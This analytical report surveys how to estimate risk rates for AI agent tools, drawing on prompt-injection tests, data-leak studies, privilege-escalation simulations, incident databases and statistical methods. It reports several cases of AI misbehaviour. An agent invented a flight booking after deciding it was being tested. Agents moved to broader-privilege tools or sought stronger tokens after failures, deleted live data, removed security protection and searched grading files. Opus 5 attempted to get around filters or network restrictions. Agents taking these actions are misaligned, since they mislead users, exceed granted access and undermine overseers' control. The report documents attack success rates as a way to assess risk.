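Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacks in a controlled test succeed 10% of the time against a coding agent and 1% of the time against a browser agent. Suppose also that in use the coding agent faces an attack in one call per million and the browser agent in one call per 10,000, and that half of successful attacks do harm. The coding agent then has 0.05 harmful attacks per million calls and the browser agent has 0.5. The browser agent is therefore ten times as risky per call, even though attacks on it succeeded a tenth as often in the test.

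### Prompt injection by setting

Few developers publish results for more than one setting. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared the safety documents of four developers. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 in general tool use, coding, computer use and web browsing. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 only on its connectors to outside services, using known attacks. Google published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3.x, and Meta used AgentDojo, a public set of 97 tasks. Comparisons between settings therefore have to rely mostly on Anthropic's tests of its own models.

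The sharpest contrast between tools comes from Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. According to an earlier VentureBeat article, attacks on it in a constrained coding environment failed every time, even after 200 attempts and without safeguards (protections a developer adds around the model). When the model operated a graphical interface instead, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The table also includes two web browsing results, one published by Anthropic for the older Opus 4.5 and one for Opus 5, from July 2026, reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

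| Setting | Model | Size of the test | Safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.6 | 200 attempts | Off | 0% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | 1 attempt | Off | 17.8% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | 200 attempts | Off | 78.6% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | 200 attempts | On | 57.1% |
| Web browsing | Opus 4.5 | 100 attempts per environment | Off | 8.0% of attempts |
| Web browsing | Opus 4.5 | 100 attempts per environment | On | 1.4% of attempts |
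| Web browsing | Opus 5 | 129 scenarios | Probably on | 0% |

This table would show that computer use is the most vulnerable, followed by browsing and then coding, only if the attacks were equally strong in each setting. Browsing faced different attacks, from Anthropic's own attacker in environments built for the purpose. Coding and computer use can be compared more fairly, because VentureBeat describes the attack as the same in both and the attacker had up to 200 attempts in each. But an attacker presumably has to word instructions differently for a screen than for a code file, and nobody has shown that the two versions were equally strong.

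The browser and computer-use results also use different units. Anthropic's 8.0% for browser use is a share of attempts, while the 78.6% for computer use must be closer to a share of environments, because it grew with the number of attempts. If an attacker makes 100 attempts in each of ten environments and succeeds once in each of eight, its success rate is 0.8% by attempt but 80% by environment. The browser and computer-use agents could therefore be about equally easy to hijack.

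An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts, in a way that is hard to predict. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a general test by Gray Swan, a security company. Strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the formula for tasks with many calls would predict 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The actual figures are lower, probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. A rate per attempt therefore can't be converted into a rate per campaign, or the other way round. The results for one attempt are more relevant to someone worried about stray malicious web pages, and those for 100 or 200 to a company that expects a determined attacker.

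Safeguards can matter more than the choice of model. In Anthropic's browser test, which made roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts for each figure, improved safeguards cut the attack success rate from 13.8% to 1.9% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 8.0% to 1.4% for Opus 4.5. The safeguards reduced the rate by a factor of six or seven, while the two models differed by less than a factor of two. An earlier version of the safeguards helped much less, leaving the rates at 10.8% and 7.6%. If a developer protects its browser agent well and its computer-use agent badly, a test of both products will mostly measure the difference in safeguards.

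The results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that the model is more resistant to prompt injection in coding, computer use and browser use, so the gap that Opus 4.6 showed in February may already have narrowed. The 0% attack success rate for browsing probably applies to the product with its safeguards, since Anthropic includes them in its tests unless it states otherwise. That rate comes from 129 scenarios. If they were a random sample of situations, the true share of vulnerable ones could still be as high as 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% interval). In Gray Swan's general test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder.

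OpenAI's results are harder to split by tool. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked on GPT-5.6, but that attacks arriving through tools and outside content succeeded more often. This supports the idea that tools add risk but does not show which tools add the most. OpenAI describes its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also tested its behaviour in browsing and workplace settings. A week after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

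### Data leaks in ordinary office work

Many of the accidents in incident records had no attacker, and a few research groups have tested for those too. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a joint study published in June 2026, Baek, Noh and colleagues at the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents leak private information while doing routine work.

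The institutes wrote 12 tasks, such as preparing welcome emails for new employees, answering a customer about a late laptop, and writing public help pages from internal records. Each of three agents attempted each task ten times at each institute, for a total of 720 runs. A fourth language model played the user and judged the runs against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an email contained an API key. If a run never reached the point where a safety criterion applied, the institutes left that criterion out for that run, because an agent that never sends an email cannot leak anything in it.

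This table adds up the results for all 12 tasks. It excludes 17 runs that hit a length limit and some others in which no safety criterion applied.

| Agent | Fully safe runs, Singapore's set-up | Fully safe runs, Korea's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 57 of 116 (49%) | 56 of 115 (49%) |
| Model B | 93 of 115 (81%) | 86 of 111 (77%) |
| Model C | 52 of 112 (46%) | 47 of 109 (43%) |

These scores are strict because a run counts as unsafe if it fails a single criterion. The agents met between 80% and 100% of the individual safety criteria. Many of the leaks happened in runs that otherwise went well. In Singapore's set-up, Models A and C answered the laptop question correctly every time, but none of those runs was fully safe.

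The results differ more by task than by tool. The laptop task used a database and email, and a refund task used both of these and a file system. In Singapore's set-up, Model A was fully correct and fully safe in 40% of its refund runs and in none of its laptop runs. One likely reason is that the institutes told the simulated customer in the laptop task to be pushy and ask for confidential details about suppliers. With a more patient customer, the combination of a database and email might have looked much safer.

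Statistical analysis also could not separate the effects of the tools, because nearly every task combined several. An agent might read a salary in a database and disclose it in an email, and it is then unclear which tool to attribute the disclosure to, as with the PocketOS deletion.

Only one of the 12 tasks, booking a flight, used a web browser, and it was the only task in which agents showed explicit awareness that they were in a simulation. In one run the booking site would not open, so the agent decided that this was a test, invented a reservation and put the flights in the user's calendar. An agent that behaves this way on a mock website may or may not be more careful on a real one. Convincing fake websites are probably harder to build than convincing fake databases, so tests of browser agents are likely to be less realistic than tests of database agents.

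Running every task twice was a useful precaution. The two institutes' safety totals agree well, but Model B was both fully correct and fully safe in 58% of runs of Singapore's six tasks in Singapore's set-up. In Korea's set-up, the figure for the same tasks was only 35%, even though the two teams had agreed on the scenarios and criteria in advance. Two laboratories that test different tools without coordinating could easily find a gap this large even if the tools made no difference.

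### Choosing a more powerful tool than the job needs

The damage an agent can do depends partly on which tool it picks. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 simulated scenarios in which an agent could choose among six tools, all able to do the job. Three had narrow powers and three had broad ones. To look up an appointment, for instance, an agent might use a tool that only reads the calendar, or one that also opens the user's emails and files. The researchers counted a case as over-privileged if, within five turns, the agent used a broad tool before trying all three narrow ones.

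They also made the narrow tools fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broad tool in only 5 scenarios, or about 1%. It switched to a broad tool in another 13 after one narrow tool failed and in 35 more after two failed, which brought the total to nearly 10%. A test in which every tool worked would have missed nine tenths of these cases. The PocketOS agent looked for a more powerful token after a login failed, so the pattern also occurs outside simulations.

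Yang and colleagues sorted the scenarios by field, and three of the eight fields roughly correspond to types of tool. The averages below weight the 11 models equally.

| Field | Average share of over-privileged cases | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 31% | 6.0% | 65.7% |
| Database | 28% | 1.2% | 67.5% |
| Infrastructure | 34% | 7.1% | 64.3% |

This behaviour varies far more between models than between fields. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest would reduce it much more than moving an agent from infrastructure to databases.

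When an agent chooses a tool with more privileges than the task needs, the user still gets the right answer and usually nothing bad follows, so the choice is also not an incident. The test measures a habit that would make some other mistake more harmful, so these percentages are not comparable to counts of harmed customers.

### Flagged commands in InfraBench

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a rate per call. It tested 18 combinations of model and coding agent on 12 system administration jobs, such as recovering a damaged database or restoring power to a server, with three attempts at each. The agents had full administrator rights and worked mostly through a shell. A language model then reviewed the logs for dangerous commands.

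It flagged 27 of 16,511 commands (0.16%), in 16 of the 515 attempts with logs (3.1%). Attempts averaged 32 commands, so about 5% of them would have contained a flag if flags had been independent. The flags clustered in fewer attempts than that, as bad calls in real use probably do.

Gao and colleagues rightly decline to call 0.16% a calibrated risk rate. In 22 of the 27 cases, the agent was looking through the test's own grading files, and 19 of those came from a single job. Most real workplaces have no such files. Without those 22 cases, five commands remain, or 0.03%. One deleted live data from one copy of a database, and another removed a security program's protection from seven machines to get around one faulty setting.

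The true number of dangerous commands might be higher. Logs were missing for about a fifth of the 648 scheduled attempts, and one model had a log for only 1 of its 36 attempts. Gao and colleagues recorded flags but kept no full record of the commands the reviewer had cleared, so a command without a flag may never have had a proper review.

The review also had no category for harmful diagnostic steps, which made at least one attempt go wrong in 13 of the 18 combinations. For example, opening a damaged database to inspect it can erase the log needed to repair it, if the agent hasn't copied the log first. Gao and colleagues found such failures by checking the state of the system afterwards. Opening a database looks harmless in a list of commands, so a monitor that looks only for obviously destructive commands would probably miss these failures and make database access look safer than it is.

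Anthropic monitors its staff's use of Opus 5 and caught the model trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to reach a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That is less than a sixteenth of InfraBench's rate. The gap doesn't measure the difference between tests and real use, because InfraBench counted commands rather than completions, looked for different things, and gave the agent a broken server each time.

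### Runs on the live internet

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has run agents with live internet access. This makes a test more realistic but also riskier, because the agents can reach other people's systems. In 10 of 122 runs (8%), the agents took actions that nobody had authorised.

With only 122 runs, the 95% interval for the rate of unsanctioned actions is wide, from about 4.5% to 14%. It accounts for chance but not for the institute's choice of tasks. All the runs had internet access, so finding out whether it made unsanctioned actions more likely would take a second group of runs with the same tasks and models but no connection.

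Small numbers would be a problem for such a comparison too. If the true rates were 8% with one tool and 4% with another, a tester would need about 550 runs with each tool to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Very few tests of agents have that many runs per tool.

### What attack tests leave out

Kumar and colleagues also used the Agent Incident Registry to check what an existing test covers. They chose InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 simulated cases of prompt injection, and matched each case to one of the registry's 12 attack surfaces. The cases fell on just three:

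| Attack surface | Tools | Cases (tools × 62 attacks) | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise assistant | 7 | 434 | 41% |
| Browser agent | 7 | 434 | 41% |
| Coding agent | 3 | 186 | 18% |
| The other nine | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The shares depend on how many tools of each kind InjecAgent includes. It combines 17 tools that a user might need with 62 attacks, which makes 1,054 cases. Dividing a surface's cases by 62 therefore gives its number of tools. Browser cases outnumber coding cases because InjecAgent includes more browser tools, not because browsers are attacked more often. Matching tools to surfaces is also a matter of judgement, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. Strictly speaking, all 1,054 cases run on the same generic test software.

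InjecAgent tests every tool against the same 62 attacks, which makes the tools easier to compare. Anthropic's results for the browser and for computer use don't come from a shared set of attacks. But a fixed set gets easier to resist as developers learn about it, while real attackers adapt.

The bigger omission is that InjecAgent has no cases without an attacker. Of the registry's 81 records in which a generative AI system acted and somebody suffered harm, 34 (42%) involved no attacker. The deletions at Replit and PocketOS would not have shown up in a test like InjecAgent, however many cases it had. According to Kumar and colleagues, testing for such failures would mean varying the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and the chances of recovery, without any malicious content.

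If most tests involve attacks, browsing will account for a disproportionate share of the bad results, which could distort a ranking of tools. An agent that reads web pages and emails is easily exposed to planted instructions, while an agent with a shell or a database can do a lot of damage just by misunderstanding its task.

### Which rankings hold up

These tests do not produce a consistent ranking of the four tool types. No test compared API calls, code execution, database access and web browsing on the same tasks, and most gave the agent several tools at once.

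A few narrower comparisons have some support. Opus 4.6 was much more vulnerable to prompt injection in computer use than in coding, and the gap is probably too large to be explained entirely by somewhat unequal attacks. But this result comes from one developer's test of one model, which the company has since replaced. In the simulations by Yang and colleagues, 9 of the 11 models made over-privileged choices more often in infrastructure tasks than in database tasks. Six models made such choices more often in coding tasks than in database tasks and five made them less often, which is about the split expected by chance.

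A test that could rank tools would give the same agent the same jobs and change only the tool. For example, testers could ask an agent to correct 500 customer records through a shell in some runs, a database tool in others and a website in the rest, then count the records it damaged. Half of the runs could include an attack, with the same planted instruction whichever tool the agent used. Most of the methods needed already exist. InjecAgent repeats its attacks across tools, Gao and colleagues check the state of a system after the agent has finished, and Baek and colleagues ran each task in two independent set-ups.

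## Estimating rates from incomplete records

Until someone runs such a test, comparisons between tools have to start from public records, which miss an unknown share of incidents. Statisticians have several methods for working with incomplete records, but most need at least one extra number, such as the reporting rate, which nobody has measured for any type of agent tool.

### Correcting for unreported incidents

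If only a tenth of a tool type's incidents reach the record, its recorded rate is a tenth of its true rate. The relative risk of two tool types is therefore off by the ratio of their reporting rates:

*R*ₒ = *R* × (*c*₁ / *c*₂)

Here *R*ₒ is the relative risk calculated from the record, *R* is the true relative risk, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the reporting rates of the two tool types. Dividing *R*ₒ by *c*₁ / *c*₂ gives *R*.

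In the invented example, the 60 code-execution incidents and 12 database incidents gave a relative risk of 0.5. Suppose these were only the recorded incidents.

| Reporting rates | Actual incidents, code | Actual incidents, database | Code, per million calls | Database, per million calls | Relative risk (code / database) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for both | 60 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Code 20%, database 5% | 300 | 240 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 0.125 |
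| Code 5%, database 20% | 1,200 | 60 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2 |

If 20% of code-execution incidents and 5% of database incidents are recorded, a database call is eight times as risky as a code-execution call. If the two percentages are swapped, a code-execution call is twice as risky as a database call. The record is the same in all three rows, so we can't use it to tell which row is right.

It is unclear which reporting rate should be higher. A company that restores its database from a backup may tell nobody, while a programmer whose agent deletes a folder on a personal laptop is free to complain about it online.

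The formula also assumes that every recorded incident is real and harmful. If a quarter of the database entries were near misses, the database rate would be a third too high before any correction for incomplete reporting.

### A worked example with assumed inputs

The Delegation Risk Framework, a website about the risks of delegating work to AI systems, shows in *Incident Database Integration* how assumed inputs can produce a rate that looks precise. Ozzie Gooen was the site's main author and wrote it over a few days with substantial help from Claude, according to its *About This Site* page. Gooen leads the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a non-profit that works on forecasting, according to the Foresight Institute's *Ozzie Gooen*. He warns readers that the numbers are illustrative and unvalidated.

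His calculation starts with about 50 chatbot incidents in the AI Incident Database over two years, and an estimated 10,000 chatbots in use. That makes 20,000 system-years, so the rate is 50 / 20,000 = 0.25% per system-year. Gooen gives a 90% interval of 0.19% to 0.33%. (Those are actually the limits of a 95% interval. The 90% interval for his distribution is about 0.20% to 0.32%.)

The interval covers only chance variation in the count of 50 incidents. It leaves out uncertainty about the number of chatbots, which Gooen puts at 10,000 without giving a source. The rate would be 1.25% with 2,000 chatbots and 0.05% with 50,000. A system-year is also an awkward unit for chatbots, because it gives ChatGPT the same weight as a chatbot on a dentist's website.

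Underreporting makes an even bigger difference. In the caveats below his calculation, Gooen suggests multiplying by 5 to 20 to get the total number of incidents. The rate would then be between 1.25% and 5% per system-year, entirely above the interval he calculated. A reader who copied only the headline rate and its interval would be confident in a number that Gooen himself thinks is far too low.

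Gooen also suggests a reporting rate for each field: 30–50% for finance, 20–40% for healthcare, 5–15% for social media and 1–5% for companies' internal tools. Their order seems plausible, but he cites no evidence for the rates. Many agents that query company databases would count as internal tools, for which 50 recorded incidents could represent 1,000 to 5,000 actual ones.

The expected damage contains a plain mistake. Gooen divides incidents into three groups and gives each a lognormal distribution, a common choice for losses because it allows a few to be very large. The mean of a lognormal distribution is higher than its median:

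mean = median × exp(*σ*² / 2)

Here *σ* measures how widely the losses spread. Gooen averages the medians and gets $533,000 per incident, but expected damage is an average of means.

| Size of incident | Share of incidents | Median loss | *σ* | Mean loss | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 60% | $5,000 | 0.5 | $5,666 | $3,399 |
| Moderate | 30% | $100,000 | 0.8 | $137,713 | $41,314 |
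| Major | 10% | $5,000,000 | 1.0 | $8,243,606 | $824,361 |
| All | 100% | | | | about $869,000 |

The correct figure for his distributions is therefore about $869,000, or 63% more. Major incidents contribute about 95% of that, so the result depends almost entirely on what he assumed about the one incident in ten that is major. Later on the same page, he groups incidents by type of failure instead, and those distributions imply a mean of about $268,000 once their weights, which add up to 95%, are rescaled to 100%. Neither set of distributions comes from measured losses.

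Small incidents are probably less likely to be recorded, so multiplying the corrected number of incidents by the average damage of the recorded ones would overstate the total loss. If 50 recorded incidents averaged $869,000 and 450 unrecorded ones averaged $5,000, the total loss would be about $45.7 million, 5% more than the recorded loss. Multiplying all 500 incidents by $869,000 would give $434.5 million.

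### Updating a rate with new evidence

Bayesian updating combines an earlier belief about a rate, called a prior, with new observations. For simple failure rates, one can treat the prior as if it were some data already collected. If the prior is worth *a* failures in *n* months and somebody then observes *k* failures in *m* months, the new estimate is

(*a* + *k*) / (*n* + *m*)

In the Delegation Risk Framework's example, the prior is equivalent to 5 failures in 100 months, or 5%. The new data, from similar systems, contain 3 failures in 100 months. Combining the two gives an updated estimate of 8 failures in 200 months, or 4%, with a 90% interval of about 2% to 7%.

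The estimate fell halfway between the prior rate and the observed rate because the prior and the data had equal weight. A weaker prior with the same 5% rate, worth half a failure in 10 months, would give 3.5 / 110 = 3.2%. A stronger one, worth 50 failures in 1,000 months, would give 53 / 1,100 = 4.8%. Anyone using this method should therefore state both the prior's rate and how much data it is worth.

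The same arithmetic works for calls and lets a company adjust a general base rate to its own experience. Suppose a company starts from the invented database rate of 12 incidents in 50 million calls, then makes 10 million database calls without an incident. If it gives the general rate full weight, its new estimate is 12 incidents in 60 million calls, or 0.20 per million. But the other systems may have been quite different from its own. If the company gives the general rate a tenth of that weight (1.2 incidents in 5 million calls), the estimate drops to 1.2 incidents in 15 million calls, or 0.08 per million.

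Updating the estimate with more public records makes it more precise but can't correct for unreported incidents. With 60 and 12 incidents, the recorded relative risk of 0.5 has a 95% interval of about 0.27 to 0.93, which accounts only for chance. With ten times as many incidents and calls, the interval would shrink to about 0.41 to 0.61. Depending on the reporting rates, the larger record would still be equally consistent with a true relative risk of 0.125 or 2.

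### When there are no recorded incidents

A company may have used a tool for a year without any harm, but this doesn't mean the rate is zero. If each of *n* calls has the same independent chance *p* of an incident, the chance of no incidents is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly

*p* = 3 / *n*

Under the rule of three, after *n* calls without an incident, one can be 95% confident that the incident rate is below 3 / *n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The same rule gives the 2.3% limit for Opus 5 in web browsing (3 / 129).

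Under this rule, it takes many harmless calls to show that an incident is rare. A million calls without harm are compatible with a rate of 3 per million, which is 25 times the invented rate for code execution. Showing that the rate was below 0.12 per million would take 25 million harmless calls, nearly as many as all the calls that Richards and colleagues collected from GitHub, and somebody would have to check every one for harm.

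If the company would notice only a share *c* of incidents, the limit rises to 3 / (*c* × *n*), which is ten times as high when *c* is 10%. If mistakes cluster within tasks, calls are not independent, so *n* should be the number of tasks. This also raises the limit, which is then a rate per task.

A count of zero can also exaggerate the difference between two tools. Suppose a record has 12 database incidents in 50 million calls and no browsing incidents in 20 million. The underlying rate of recorded browsing incidents could still be as high as 3 / 20 = 0.15 per million calls, which is more than half the database rate of 12 / 50 = 0.24 per million.

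### Estimating what two databases both missed

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and fish again. If a quarter of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. The same method can estimate the number of incidents, with two incident databases in place of the two catches.

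The overlap that Wang and colleagues found makes it possible to try this. Six incidents with "agent" in the title were in both databases, out of 20 in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, so AIAAIC had 37.5% of the other database's incidents. If it also had 37.5% of all such events, the total would be 20 / 0.375 = 53. A standard correction for small samples gives

(20 + 1) × (16 + 1) / (6 + 1) − 1 = 50

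Together, the two databases contain 30 different events, so about 20 would be missing from both. Given chance alone, the total could be anywhere from the 30 known events to about 70.

The result does not credibly supply the missing reporting rate, because the method requires that an event in one database be no more likely than any other event to appear in the second. Both databases rely heavily on the news, so they will probably both include widely covered accidents and both miss those that no journalist hears about.

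Suppose there were 10 famous events, each with an 80% chance of reaching AIAAIC and a 70% chance of reaching the AI Incident Database, and 400 obscure events, each with chances of 3% and 2.25%. On average, AIAAIC would have 20 events, the AI Incident Database 16, and about six would be in both. Wang and colleagues found these same numbers, but the true total in this example would be 410 rather than 50.

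Searching by title causes an error in the other direction. If one database used "agent" in its title for an event and the other used "coding assistant", the event would not count as shared. This makes the overlap too small and the estimated total too large. These numbers don't show how far the two errors offset each other.

The wider search by Wang and colleagues shows how unstable the method is. It found 979 records, of which only 29 were duplicates. The same calculation would give a total of over 7,000 candidate events, almost twice the 3,754 records that the two databases held on all kinds of AI incidents. The databases together contain more than half of the relevant events according to the title comparison, but about 13% according to the wider search. One possible reason for the gap is that comparing titles and descriptions missed many duplicates. If the wider search had the same overlap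 as the title comparison, it would have had about 160 shared events.

Estimating reporting rates by tool type would require repeating the calculation for each type. Six shared events spread over four types would leave one or two in each, and a type's estimated total roughly halves if it has two shared events instead of one. Kumar and colleagues are right not to estimate reporting rates from the 115 duplicates in their own collection, because their sources overlap and duplicates can't reveal how many events nobody disclosed. A better second list would come from a source that doesn't depend on publicity, such as a hosting company's log of requests to restore deleted data.

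### What aviation and data-breach records can support

Aviation has collected incident reports for much longer, with its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) dating from 1976. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, funds it and NASA runs it. Pilots, mechanics and others report confidentially, and the FAA offers them limited immunity from penalties if they file within ten days. Companies that run AI agents have no comparable incentive to report incidents.

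Even so, the FAA advises against using the reports to determine distributions or trends in general. Some people don't know about the system, some parts of the aviation community are more motivated to report than others, and people may decide whether to report an incident based on how serious it seems. The immunity may also bias the reports, since someone who has broken a rule has more reason to file. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not verify the reports. Both organisations still value them as a way to find hazards, or as a starting point for research.

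NASA also tried to measure rates directly, by surveying pilots. According to the National Academies, the survey asked how many hours and flight legs each pilot had flown, to provide denominators, and then how many events of various types had occurred. Although the survey measured exposure, a review described in *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) concluded that the survey's data should not be used to measure rates or trends either.

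Data breaches are closer to agent incidents, because victims often have reasons to keep quiet. Verizon, a telecommunications company, compiles breach records in a common format called VERIS. Its *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) gives a maximum random error of only 0.5 percentage points for incidents, but the researchers do not claim that the sample represents all breaches, and they acknowledge that publicly disclosed breaches are more likely to reach them than classified ones. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) describes its data as "a sample of convenience", meaning whatever cases the researchers could get.

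Verizon's researchers also treat "unknown" as unmeasured and leave such records out of the sample size. They don't analyse groups of fewer than five, and they give no counts or percentages for groups of fewer than 30. Under these rules, the tool-access field in the Agent Incident Registry would have a sample size of zero. The registry's 81 records with realized harm would be too few to give percentages for most, if not all, of its 12 attack surfaces.

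Verizon supports a public collection in the same format, the VERIS Community Database. Verizon says that most of its cases were chosen at random from a list of candidates, but that healthcare breaches and some priority cases were added deliberately. The project page gives the number of each by year so that researchers can correct for this selection. In 2016, for example, 516 of the 1,996 candidates were healthcare cases. Editors of agent registries could also publish yearly counts of the incidents they found by searching for a particular product.

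HALOCK Security Labs and the Center for Internet Security have used this public collection to estimate risk. Their method, explained in Verizon's 2024 report, gives a type of asset, such as servers, a high score if it appears in many incidents and has weak protection. They call this score "expectancy" rather than "probability" because it has no time frame. They assume that some incident will happen, and use the score to indicate which assets are likely to be involved.

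A count of agent incidents by tool could support a similar score. If 60 of 72 recorded incidents involved code execution, a company might expect its next incident to involve it as well, provided its agents used tools in about the same proportions as everyone else's. The company could not tell from the count how likely that incident was, or whether a database call was safer than code execution.

Even when the law requires organisations to report incidents, the reports may omit the information an analyst needs. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026), 36 American states require organisations to report breaches to the attorney general or another agency. Yet the Identity Theft Resource Center's *H1 2025 Data Breach Analysis* (2025) found that 1,191 breach notices, or 69% of the total, did not specify how the attack had happened.

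When most records don't name a tool, even which of two tool types had more incidents can be uncertain. Suppose 100 agent incidents each involved either code execution or database access, but only 20 were recorded as code execution and 11 as database access, with no tool named for the other 69. Code execution could have had anywhere from a quarter as many incidents as database access (20 against 80) to about eight times as many (89 against 11).

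### Lessons from public health

Epidemiologists also work with delayed and incomplete reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying their methods to AI incidents. It adjusts incident counts for reporting delays, exposure and media attention, then places each kind of incident in one of six phases. In order, the phases are no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, common but unmitigated, common but mitigated, and rare and mitigated. A phase is much less precise than a rate, but it may be enough to decide whether a problem needs more attention.

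California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year. These reports gave Abraham and colleagues a rare chance to check a public record, the AI Incident Database, against better data. The monthly numbers from the two sources were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting raised the correlation to only 0.199.

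The phases did not match either. Abraham and colleagues classified each month twice, once from each source, and the two results agreed 15.3% of the time. Chance alone would have produced 9.7%, which gives a kappa of 0.062, or almost no real agreement. (They count 85 overlapping months, although the dates they give span only 74.)

McGregor, one of the paper's co-authors, runs the AI Incident Database. The result is sobering, but it somewhat overstates the problem because the two sources cover different events. California's reports include minor collisions that no newspaper would mention, while the incident database includes crashes in other states and crashes involving Teslas with a human supervisor. A record that undercounts collisions overall can still be fairly useful for finding the serious ones.

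Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents stayed roughly flat while the cars drove more, so the rate per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues attribute the number of incidents to growth in driving, not worsening safety. But the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.274), so the data are also compatible with no change.

Because the automatic method failed, Abraham and colleagues recommend that panels of experts decide the phase, using the statistics as one input. As an illustration, they read the incident reports themselves and identified when Waymo and Cruise began to operate in California and when Cruise stopped. This is a sensible way to use the reports, but it does not test a panel, and the changes they identified were in the amount of driving rather than in its safety. Experts assessing agents' tools would have even less information,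 since nobody publishes a measure of use comparable to miles driven.

A companion paper, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), addresses rates more directly. It starts by specifying exactly what to count, in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject, O the opportunity for harm, R the risk event and T the time period. For a tool, the question might be "Among coding agents that can change live databases, how many delete data without permission per year?"

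They then estimate whether harm and exposure are growing, and which is growing faster. This requires a weaker assumption than comparing two tools does. The share of incidents that are recorded only has to stay the same from year to year. If 5% of database incidents are recorded every year, the 5% cancels out when we compare database access this year with last year, even if nobody knows the figure. The assumption may still fail for agents, because journalists have become much more interested in them.

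Mengesha and colleagues treat the number in an incident database as a lower limit on harm, since the true number can't be smaller if the records are accurate. As an example, they looked at conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 12 records represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, because a few of them covered many people. Even the lower limit can therefore depend on how someone interprets a few records.

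They give no estimate if the plausible range for harm or exposure spans more than a factor of 100, and they regard this as a finding in itself. McGregor told a workshop in May 2026 that estimating the current level of AI incidents was possible but "super hard".

### How far the bounds can narrow

An analyst can calculate the relative risk under every combination of inputs that seems defensible, instead of choosing one reporting rate. Gooen's multiplier of 5 to 20 corresponds to reporting rates between 20% and 5%. This range is an explicit assumption with no measured basis. Applying it separately to each tool type gives the two extremes in the earlier table.

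The number of database calls is also uncertain. Anthropic's published breakdown of calls by field of work is consistent with database access making up 3% or 30% of calls. Out of a billion calls, that is 30 million or 300 million, compared with the 50 million assumed so far. This table keeps the 60 and 12 recorded incidents and the 500 million code-execution calls, and adds one source of uncertainty at a time.

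| What is uncertain | Lowest relative risk (code / database) | Highest | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance only (95% interval) | 0.27 | 0.93 | 3.5 |
| Reporting rates only, 5% to 20% for each tool type | 0.125 | 2 | 16 |
| Reporting rates and database exposure | 0.075 | 12 | 160 |
| Reporting rates, database exposure and chance | 0.04 | 22 | about 550 |

Because reporting and exposure are both uncertain, code execution could be anywhere from a thirteenth as risky as database access to twelve times as risky. This range is wider than the factor of 100 at which Mengesha and colleagues would decline to estimate harm or exposure, and there seems to be no good reason to accept a wider range for a ratio of the two. The table also understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that every record names the right tool.

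For real tools, the public evidence doesn't give even these bounds. The three well-known deletions and outages described earlier include anywhere from zero to three code-execution incidents, depending on the rule for assigning blame. When either tool type's count could be zero, the ratio between them can't be usefully bounded.

The direction of a bias is sometimes easier to defend than its size. If public records overrepresent lost databases relative to browsing mistakes, the recorded ratio of database access risk to browsing risk is an upper limit on the true ratio. If the recorded ratio were 4, the true ratio would be at most 4 and could be below 1.

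Better exposure data would help most when the recorded gap between two tools is large. Suppose developers published call counts by tool type, and one type had ten times the recorded incident rate of another, with a 95% interval of 7 to 14. Allowing for a fourfold difference in reporting in either direction would widen the interval to between 1.75 and 56. The company would still not know how much riskier the first type was, but it could be fairly sure which of the two was riskier.

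## Expert scores used in place of incident rates

Companies have to decide which tools an agent may use long before incident rates with useful bounds are available. Several groups have therefore written scoring schemes in which people or language models judge how risky a tool is. Most of these scores reflect the damage an incident could do. When a score includes likelihood, that likelihood is also a judgement, rather than a rate calculated by dividing incidents by use.

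### Scores for what a tool could do

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a scheme for financial institutions that gives each of an agent's tools one of four weights:

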